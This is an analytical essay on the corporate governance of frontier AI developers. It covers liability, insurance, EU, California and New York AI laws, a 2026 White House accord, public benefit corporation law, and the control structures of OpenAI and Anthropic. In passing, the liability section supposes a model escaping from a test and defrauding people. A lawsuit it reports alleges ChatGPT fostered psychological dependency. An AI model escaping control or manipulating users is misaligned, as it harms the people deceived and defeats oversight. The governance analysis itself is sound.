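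Many American states have long allowed directors to consider groups other than shareholders when they sell a company. Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel examined private equity firms' purchases of sizeable public companies in those states between 2000 and 2019. Directors negotiated good prices for shareholders, and often payments and continued jobs for executives. They almost never limited the buyer's freedom to dismiss workers, and when they did, the workers could not enforce the limit.

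This is good evidence that merely permitting directors to protect outsiders achieves little. It is weaker evidence about a binding duty to protect them, because the statutes didn't impose one. Shareholders also have the most to gain from a board that ignores everyone else when a company is being sold, although the researchers doubt that the need for shareholders' approval explains their findings.

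Their objection about accountability matters more for AI. A director who must serve everyone can defend almost any decision by naming a group that it helped. Shareholders lose a clear standard for judging her, while the other groups get neither a vote nor the right to sue. The head of an AI company could claim to be serving humanity either by releasing a model early to help patients awaiting new drugs or by holding it back to protect the public.

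Reserving board seats for outsiders would not obviously help. Bebchuk and Tallarita ask who would elect the director representing society's interest in slowing climate change. It would be even harder to decide who should elect a director for the future victims of an AI-assisted epidemic, since nobody knows who they are. The other directors could also outvote that representative.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also fear that trust in directors' goodwill will weaken the demand for legislation. They quote the corporate lawyer Martin Lipton and his colleagues, who wrote that new laws were unnecessary if companies and investors embraced stakeholder capitalism. The quotation shows that some people make this argument, but not that any legislature has acted on it. Anthropic, whose governance is far from conventional, is at least one counterexample in AI, since it publicly supported California's main AI safety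 law in 2025.

### Liability and insurance

Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, starts from the record of tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol. He argues that investors in harmful products have often recovered their money and more while the victims went without full compensation. He therefore calls it nonsense to say, as economists often do, that shareholders are residual claimants, who get paid only after the company has met everyone else's claims.

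He would therefore begin with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes, however careful it was. Once people know how to measure safety, a company could defend itself with reliable evidence that its system was safer than human judgement alone, but it could never plead ignorance of how the system works. Because the company would have to pay for injuries to strangers, its directors would have a financial reason to ask for evidence of safety before a product goes on sale.

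Strine also wants courts to look through shell companies and offshore subsidiaries until they find a parent with enough money to pay. If no such parent exists, he would make individual investors liable. That would abandon limited liability in the cases where it lets shareholders avoid paying for most of the damage. It could work well against a thinly funded subsidiary, but using it against a giant listed company would mean pursuing millions of pensioners through their funds, and they could not pay for a catastrophe either.

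Compulsory insurance is the milder remedy. The earlier project had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm and a 99% chance of earning $10 billion. Full cover would cost at least $50 billion, so the board would abandon the project. But no insurer could pay $5 trillion. If the law required only $20 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $200 million, and the board would go ahead.

Even limited cover would give an insurer with $20 billion to lose a good reason to inspect the company. But the insurer would be concerned only with losses up to $20 billion, much as shareholders are concerned only with losses up to the value of their shares. American nuclear law has the same limitation. Reactor operators share a pool of roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about damages beyond that.

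The policy researcher Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks liability is the wrong tool when a customer misuses a model. Nobody sues the electricity company when a criminal uses a computer. He imagines a world of apes in which one finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and asks whether whoever sells the water should be liable for everything the drinkers do with that intelligence.

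He also objects on practical grounds that lawyers would sue the richest company in the chain rather than the one most at fault, and that juries without expertise would end up writing the first safety standards. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in such cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

The electricity comparison is less convincing than it looks because a power company cannot tell what its customers are doing, whereas an AI developer can often read requests and refuse them. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He also agrees with Strine that a developer should pay if its own model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, so they disagree less than it first appears.

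### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

Liability applies after the damage is done, and it influences a board only as far as directors believe that someone will survive to sue and that the company will be able to pay. Other legal tools apply earlier.

Licensing is the strongest of the outside legal controls on a company. The company may not release a product until a regulator is satisfied that it is safe, so the board has to produce evidence of safety instead of waiting for others to show that it is dangerous. Drug companies work under this rule. Its weakness is that the regulator has to understand the product. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff, and one of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

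The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 rely mainly on developers to assess their own risks and report incidents to the authorities, with fines for those that fail to. Neither law requires a licence for general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
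| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

EU law requires developers of the most capable AI models to test for and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm across the Union. Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market.

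Whether the fines matter to a board depends on how much the company would save by breaking the rules. A developer with annual revenue of €50 billion could be fined at most €1.5 billion. If it saw an even chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be €750 million, which would not by itself deter it from skipping a safeguard that cost more. Losing the European market would hurt it much more. California's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

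SB 53 probably does more through information than through fines. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It may not retaliate against staff who work on such risks for taking their concerns to the authorities. It must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for warnings, and share the warnings with its directors at least every quarter. The board of Blue Bell, the ice cream maker, had no comparable reporting system when the company's product killed three people.

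Mandatory audits address a different weakness. Without them, the board hears about safety mainly from the managers who want to release the product. Under SB 53, developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to be audited. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An audit helps a board only if the auditor is free to report bad news. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public body to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred those auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would take a smaller step for AI by creating a state register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

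### Catastrophes that break no law

Directors already have a duty to oversee the company, and some lawyers think that boards mainly need to take it seriously. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that the established duties are enough, provided that directors ask who is responsible for an outcome and what evidence shows that the controls work.

Delaware judges distinguish between breaking the law and taking a bad risk. When Citigroup lost billions on subprime mortgages, shareholders accused its directors of ignoring the warning signs. In 2009 Chancellor Chandler dismissed most of the case, including the oversight claim, because directors are not liable for failing to foresee a business risk. The directors of an AI developer that releases a dangerous model in a country with no rule against it could rely on the same reasoning.

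*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a presentation to a conference in Hamburg, describes how liability verdicts can change directors' duties. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenage user, and set damages of $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. Once a jury has found a product unreasonably dangerous, the board can no longer treat the danger as an ordinary business risk. Product safety becomes central to legal compliance, and directors have to monitor it.

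A lawsuit against OpenAI, *Raine*, could have a similar effect at a frontier developer. The plaintiffs allege that a version of ChatGPT fostered psychological dependency, and that the company overrode its safety team's request for more testing so it could launch before a competitor. If that is true, the request was the kind of warning that directors are not allowed to knowingly ignore.

This route works for frequent, small harms because early verdicts put directors on notice about later injuries, but a catastrophe may have no smaller predecessor. Even where the duty applies, it "requires attention without specifying conclusions", according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*. Directors could commission every test, read the alarming results, discuss them at length and still approve the release. If the disaster then bankrupted the company, shareholders would have little to gain from suing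 on its behalf, and the victims could not bring that suit.

Outside law partly makes up for the weaknesses of corporate governance, because directors may not knowingly let a company break the law. Under California's SB 53, a developer that violates its published safety framework faces a $1 million penalty. A board that knowingly allowed the violation would also risk a claim for disloyalty, so the law matters more to directors than the size of the penalty suggests. But the board could avoid the claim by weakening the framework first, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. A statute with fixed minimum standards would stop a company from weakening its framework below them.

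Directors also have to understand what they read. Strine recalls that Enron protected itself against a fall in its own share price through entities funded with Enron shares, so the protection would fail when the share price fell. Most of the directors were respectable, and any of them could have exposed the flaw by asking how the arrangement would work in a crisis.

Strine blames part of the problem on an obsession with board independence. At 65% of S&P 500 companies, the chief executive is the only director who is not independent, and the independent directors are 63 years old on average. Few of them have worked recently with the technology they oversee. He recommends a separate committee for the risks of the company's main business, because audit committees are already busy with the accounts and consist mostly of financial experts. He also recommends that directors see the AI in use and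 that the pay committee's role expand to include listening to the workforce.

Boeing's case suggests that a board committee on AI risk would have legal as well as practical value. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, partly because no board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. An AI risk committee would need its own budget for outside advice, or it would depend on the managers it is supposed to check.

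### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which adopts several of these instruments in voluntary form. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An external auditor and an independent board committee provide two more layers of oversight.

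Trump called this "self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was nonetheless considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

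Officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance.

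Deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has done what it promised, but they don't set a standard for the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance and has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is the right question to ask about an auditor that the company chooses and pays. The board committee's independence is open to similar doubt. At Meta and SpaceX a founder holds enough votes to decide who sits on the board, so a director can be independent of management on paper and still owe her seat to the chief executive.

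The accord may have a little more legal effect than its signatories intended. A listed company that falsely tells investors it has an external safety auditor risks a lawsuit. That gives boards a reason to describe their safeguards accurately, though not to improve them.

### Private regulators with public licences

Ball expects a central regulator to be too slow and rigid, and proposes a middle course between that and a voluntary accord. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit it once a year. In return, certified developers would be immune from lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse of their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

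Boards would then have a reason to pay for safety certification. Ball wants several certifying bodies to compete, partly to keep costs down and partly because nobody yet knows how best to regulate AI. He borrows much of this from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, although their version requires companies to choose a regulator. Similarly, California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage.

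An obvious objection is that developers would choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission can revoke the licence of a body that overlooks serious failings, and every developer that body certified then loses its immunity. A careful company would therefore avoid a body that certifies careless ones.

The answer is clever but has two weaknesses. A large developer could be the only client of a lenient body, so it would not share any other company's risk. And if one body certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, so the commission might well decide not to do it. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. They competed for fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, gave top grades to securities that later collapsed, and mostly kept their official status after the 2008 crisis.

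Ball suggests a variation that would suit catastrophic risk better. The immunity could end, or shrink to a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, once property damage passed $500 million or deaths passed a set number. Developers would then stay protected against large numbers of small claims but still have an incentive to prevent a disaster.

### Delay, lobbying, borders and irreversible harm

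Outside law can't restrain companies until it takes effect, which can take years. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it included no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the power to fine the developers of such models began in August 2026. Ball adds that laws often define dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. The first "reasoning" models gained much of their ability from later training, so they fell below some of these thresholds despite being at the frontier. He would instead regulate the companies, including their internal use of models and their research practices. That would help a law keep up with the technology but wouldn't speed up its passage.

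Lobbying may explain some of the delay. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains neither requirement. The governor said SB 1047 focused too much on model size and too little on how people used the models, so it is hard to know how much the companies' opposition mattered.

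Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that corporate leaders who fight every law that would cost them money are unlikely to protect the public at their own expense when no law makes them. They are replying to people who cite lobbying as a reason to rely on enlightened boards. This is a good argument against trusting ordinary directors, but not against proposals to give someone else control of the company, since a different controller might lobby differently.

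To curb corporate lobbying, Strine would ban companies from giving to partisan committees and allow other political spending only under a plan approved by a supermajority of shareholders. A founder with enough votes could approve that plan alone. Musk has enough votes at SpaceX to meet a two-thirds requirement, although Zuckerberg does not at Meta.

National borders are a harder problem. Strine observes that companies have played rich countries off against one another on tax and labour rights, and he expects some small states to sell AI companies protection from liability. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this, because it applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer has its headquarters. A developer that doesn't offer its model there escapes the Act, even though the model could still harm Europeans. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military,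 defence or national security purposes, so even the most ambitious of these laws barely addresses the military stakes.

Ball sees no path to a global regulator while the United States and China are in open rivalry, and would build domestic institutions that other countries could later copy. Strine hopes rich democracies will at least cooperate, but thinks stopping the technology is impossible, citing the attempt to limit nuclear weapons. Yet President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Treaties and inspections were only part of the reason, and a model is much easier to copy than a uranium enrichment plant, but the nuclear record suggests that imperfect controls can still slow the spread of a dangerous technology.

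If a harm would be too large for anyone to compensate, the case for outside law depends on controls that apply before it happens. Tallarita doubts that a board could do anything about an AI system beyond anyone's control. In a passage that Jotwell quotes, Tallarita calls for "extraordinary legal controls" like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

Board Agenda quotes him as saying that good corporate governance "can help in the transitional phase" before governments take over. If Bebchuk and Tallarita are right, directors who answer to shareholders will have little incentive during that phase to give up profit for safety. The phase could last for years in the United States, where the federal government has so far preferred an accord to a statute.

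## The case for companies controlled by a mission body

Laws can take years to come into force, and until they do, someone inside the company has to decide whether a new model is safe to release. Supporters of mission control don't want that person's job to depend on shareholders, so they would give the deciding votes to a mission body. A mission body is a nonprofit, trust or board that has power over a company to protect a purpose other than profit, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have one.

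The designers bring in investors because frontier research costs far more than donors will give. OpenAI's nonprofit collected about $130 million in donations, while Anthropic had raised more than a thousand times that, $141.1 billion in capital, by the end of June 2026. The Anthropic figure comes from its S-1, the registration document for its share offering, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

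In an ordinary company, the investors who put up this money would get votes as well as a share of the profits. Under this design, they keep their claim on the profits, but people who don't stand to gain from those profits choose some or all of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the aim as giving directors the right accountability and incentives at "key junctures", when the company's decisions will have consequences far beyond it. Managers would still make most of an AI company's decisions, which don't have such wide consequences.

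The project with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm earned shareholders $4.9 billion on average and cost everyone else $45 billion. A mission body is attractive here because a trustee without shares would get none of the $4.9 billion, so she would have no financial reason to approve the project. She would have none to reject it either, so Tallarita's objection that independence from investors doesn't make anyone pursue safety applies to her as much as to any director. The design therefore relies heavily on finding trustees who care about the losses to everyone else.

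In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust wrote that the company regarded it as "a kind of modest experiment", which they hoped would produce both profit and public good. They also gave stockholders a way to override it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), and each has a mission body. PBC status changes what directors may consider, and the mission body affects who the directors are.

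### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders and a board. Section 362 of Delaware's corporation statute requires its charter to name at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders in their role as shareholders. The definition covers art, religion, medicine and technology, so founders can choose almost anything. NDTV Profit summarises Anthropic's stated benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

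Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A director satisfies her duty if her decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is very close to the business judgment rule. Even getting the balance badly wrong does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purpose of damages, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

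The directors of a PBC could therefore turn down the $5 trillion project because it endangered strangers, and shareholders would have no good claim over the lost $4.9 billion. They could probably also approve it, if they had studied the evidence and honestly believed that the benefits to patients or customers outweighed the danger. An ordinary board can usually find a business reason to reject such a project too, so the main difference is that a PBC's board can say it is doing so because of the danger to strangers.

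This freedom matters most when somebody wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by Boston 25 News, cites Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. In his view, Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police a public square. The directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern against the price.

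People harmed by the company cannot sue under the statute. Under Section 365, directors owe them no duty, and only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is a smaller stake. In an ordinary Delaware company, the owner of a single share can sue on the company's behalf.

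For a giant company, listing on an exchange greatly lowers this threshold. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of Anthropic, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. At the $83 that investors paid in the company's share offering, 2% would cost about $28 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Before the listing, only the very largest shareholders could have met the threshold without recruiting others, but now a moderately rich individual can. In this respect, listing makes a company's commitment to its mission easier to enforce, although people tend to worry that it will weaken that commitment. OpenAI was still private when it became a PBC at a valuation of about $500 billion, so plaintiffs there needed around $10 billion of shares.

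PBCs must also report to their shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people they affect. Under Section 366, the board chooses the standards for measuring this, and a company needs an outside assessment only if its charter or bylaws require one. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor whom Boston 25 News also quoted, doubts that people immersed in Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit.

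Several PBCs are already publicly traded, including the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, though all are much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. In a PBC with ordinary voting shares, investors can vote out directors who give up too much profit for the public's sake, which a mission body is supposed to prevent.

### OpenAI as a nonprofit and a capped-profit company

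OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders said they wanted to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make money for anyone. Backers pledged $1 billion but donated only a fraction of it.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded they would need billions of dollars for computing power. They set up a subsidiary that could accept investment and give employees a financial stake, while the nonprofit's board kept control of it. Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors had to accept in writing that the mission came before their returns.

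OpenAI called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any money above the cap would go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion:

| What the stake would earn without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
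| $5 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns made no difference if the company was only ordinarily successful. An investor who made fifty times her money would be in the same position as a shareholder in a conventional company, and would want much the same things from the board. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which its founders thought was a real possibility if they built machines that could do most human work.

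The cap could also change which risks investors wanted the company to take. Suppose OpenAI had to choose between a steady plan that would turn the $10 million into $500 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of turning it into $10 billion and a 90% chance of losing everything. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $1 billion on average, twice as much as the steady plan. With the cap, it is worth only $100 million to the investor, so she prefers the steady plan even if nobody supervises her or appeals to her conscience.

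Some temptation to gamble remains, however, because the nonprofit would get nothing from the steady plan and an average of $900 million from the gamble. Directors who believe in a cause can find money for it almost as persuasive as a personal bonus. The cap also doesn't deter gambles with a prize below 100 times the investment.

OpenAI's nonprofit board formally had complete authority. It could dismiss the chief executive by a simple vote, as it did with Sam Altman in November 2023. Investors grew less willing to accept this arrangement as the sums invested increased, and some of the money they promised in 2024 and 2025 depended on OpenAI changing its structure.

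In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC that would run the business itself. The nonprofit would own shares in it but lose control. OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both supervise the nonprofit and could have gone to court to stop it from giving up its control or its assets for too little.

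### OpenAI's recapitalisation in 2025

OpenAI finished the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The subsidiary became a PBC called OpenAI Group, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and investors' old stakes became ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

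Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps added up to $1 trillion and that investors had first claim on all profits until they reached them. If OpenAI eventually paid out $900 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old system, but a 26% stake would bring it $234 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps and would now receive $1.3 trillion, plus whatever the warrant was worth. The two systems would give it the same amount if OpenAI paid out about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit gained in the moderately good outcomes and lost in the extreme ones that the cap was meant for.

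The Foundation has special voting rights that give it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. This control does not depend on the size of its stake. Microsoft has a slightly larger stake but cannot appoint any directors.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can review how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The committee can demand safeguards, and it can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair when the deal closed was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who sat on the Foundation's board and could attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. A conventional board can set up a committee with similar powers and later abolish it, but OpenAI Group's board cannot abolish this one because it belongs to the Foundation.

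The attorneys general let the recapitalisation go ahead on terms that included the committee's powers. OpenAI Group must have the same mission as the Foundation and give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who were not on the company's board. OpenAI also promised California that it would stay in the state.

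The most unusual term requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. That goes well beyond section 365, which would have them balance the two. If they think the $5 trillion project would be bad for humanity, they cannot approve it for the sake of the $4.9 billion. But they may well disagree about which questions count as safety questions. Launching a model a month early, for example, is both a commercial and a safety decision, and the directors themselves are the first to classify it.

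The design has two other weaknesses. When the deal closed, nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's. A director who had approved a launch for the company would have to overrule herself to block it for the Foundation. Two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board can object, but the others can outvote them.

The Foundation also has a financial stake in OpenAI, contrary to the theory behind mission bodies. A safety delay that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would have cost the Foundation about $13 billion at the October 2025 valuation. It could otherwise spend that money on its charitable programmes, for which it announced an initial commitment of $25 billion. Foundation-owned firms such as Novo Nordisk face the same tension, although a mistake at a frontier AI developer could do far more damage.

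The terms may also change. A critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

### Anthropic's trust, founders and five classes of shares

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up the company as a PBC in 2021. In 2023, at the close of its Series C fundraising round, Anthropic created a special class of stock for a new Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust was to elect more directors in stages, until it elected a majority of the board.

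The trust has five seats, and the trustees choose their own successors. Lichtenberg reports that four seats were filled in October 2026. The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have, but none of the four made a career in it. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The lack of a safety specialist may not matter much for choosing directors, which is most of what trustees do, but it would matter more if they had to judge for themselves whether managers were hiding a technical danger.

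When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it added a second group of controllers, its founders. The company now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Right to profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | Yes | One per share, but together only 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |
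| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC, which holds the only share | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | No | Elects the directors in a majority of the board's seats |

Amazon and Google have therefore invested in Anthropic without getting a say in general shareholder votes. A partner can't use its Class N shares to influence Anthropic, but if it sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, they become Class A shares, which give the buyer ordinary votes.

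The founders hold a fixed 50.1% of the vote, which issuing more stock does not dilute. Their economic stake is only roughly 10% of the company, or about 1.7 billion shares, based on the holdings Financial Express lists. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote. Supporters can argue that this makes the founders a sort of mission body, since they would have much less to gain from profit than ordinary controlling shareholders. But even 2% of Anthropic was worth around $28 billion at the offering price, so they would still have a large financial interest.

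Each founder in the LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven, who would together own less than 6% of the company, can direct a majority of Anthropic's general votes. Public investors have real influence only if a majority of the founders can't agree, because the share's votes are then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes.

The Straits Times reported from a draft of the filing that founders lose their place in the LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or give cause for removal. The Class F share expires once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, power becomes more concentrated as founders leave. If only three remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, but doubts that this will happen before AI has transformed the world.

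### What the public bought

Anthropic sold about 980 million Class A shares at $83 each in November 2026 and raised roughly $81 billion. Stan calls it the largest initial public offering on record. The shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at just over $97, about 17% above the offering price.

The buyers acquired a claim on about 6% of the company's profits and very little power. They can vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose, but the founders can always outvote them. The founders also own more Class A shares than the company sold in the offering, so they hold a large part of the remaining 49.9% of the votes. Anthropic warned investors in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". But Delaware law gives a class of shareholders its own vote on charter amendments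 that would harm that class's particular rights, so the founders couldn't simply cancel the public's claim on profits.

Public investors have no vote on the trust's directors, but they can sell their shares. If enough of them do, the falling price will make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in stock, and the share structure does not protect against that.

### Who chooses the seventh director

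After the offering, Anthropic's board has seven seats. The holders of Class F and Class A shares elect three directors, so in practice the founders choose them. Two of the three are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who is the company's president and chairs the board. The other four seats are Class T, and at least formally they belong to the trust.

Press accounts differ on how freely the trust can choose its fourth director. The Straits Times, working from the September draft, reported that the trust elects four directors. Boston 25 News reported in November that the trust elects three directly and nominates the seventh member of the board. Nobody can appoint or remove that member, it said, without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which it expected the founders to control.

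The November account is more specific, and other evidence supports it. Anthropic wrote in the filing that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove Class T directors, a word it would not need if the authority were complete. thezvi, who read the filing closely, also calls one of the Class T seats trickier than the rest. The trust therefore has to nominate the seventh director, and a committee that the founders are likely to control has to agree, so the trust and the founders each have a veto.

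A trust that freely chose four of the seven directors would control the board. With only three, it has as many as the founders, and the seventh director has the deciding vote whenever the two sides disagree. Both sides have to accept the person who takes that seat, which probably favours moderate candidates. That director can then disappoint either side without much fear, because neither can remove her alone.

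### The failsafe after the listing

Before the listing, Anthropic's structure included a failsafe that let a supermajority of stockholders change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's designers included it to protect stockholders in case the trustees used their power badly, which is a reasonable fear about a handful of people who choose their own successors. The required supermajority grew over time because the designers expected to need a stronger commitment as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details, which left outsiders unable to tell how easily stockholders could use the failsafe.

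A power to override the trust survived the listing, but its holders have changed. thezvi reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them, presumably by voting their Class E shares, which carry votes only on special matters. thezvi adds that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares she has pledged to charity, and that the class expires when the founders' Class F share does.

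Linking votes to charitable pledges is a clever way to keep the override away from people who want it for the money. Employees who have pledged most of their shares get the most votes, and they have less to gain personally from a higher share price. But they work for the founders, and many presumably joined because they trusted the founders' judgement. In a dispute between founders and trustees, these voters are therefore likely to lean towards the founders from the start. Amazon and Google, whose Class N shares have no general vote, seem to have lost any influence the old failsafe might have given them.

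### Replacing the chief executive

Only Anthropic's board can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. As NDTV Profit notes, the trust has no direct power to do so. If all seven directors attend the meeting, dismissing him takes four votes.

Suppose the trustees lose confidence in Amodei. If all four Class T directors agree with them, the board can replace him in one step. If the directors disagree, the trustees first have to replace them and then wait for the new board to vote. The trustees can freely replace only three, which leaves them one vote short. For the fourth vote, they need to persuade the seventh director, get the nominating committee's consent to replace her, or win over one of the directors the founders elected, two of whom are Amodei and his sister. Gadinis likewise warns that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board. Meanwhile, the founders and employees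 could also use their power to overrule the trust.

The founders can't easily remove Amodei either. Four of them could use the Class F share to vote him off the board, but he would still be chief executive. To dismiss him from that job, the three directors they elect would need a fourth vote from a director in a Class T seat. A deadlock leaves the chief executive in place, so the arrangement protects any chief executive who keeps the support of at least one side.

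On paper, OpenAI's Foundation has an easier way to remove the chief executive. It appoints every director of OpenAI Group, so it could install a board willing to vote for dismissal. No founder or investor can veto its appointments, but directors who sit on both boards would have to act against their own earlier decisions.

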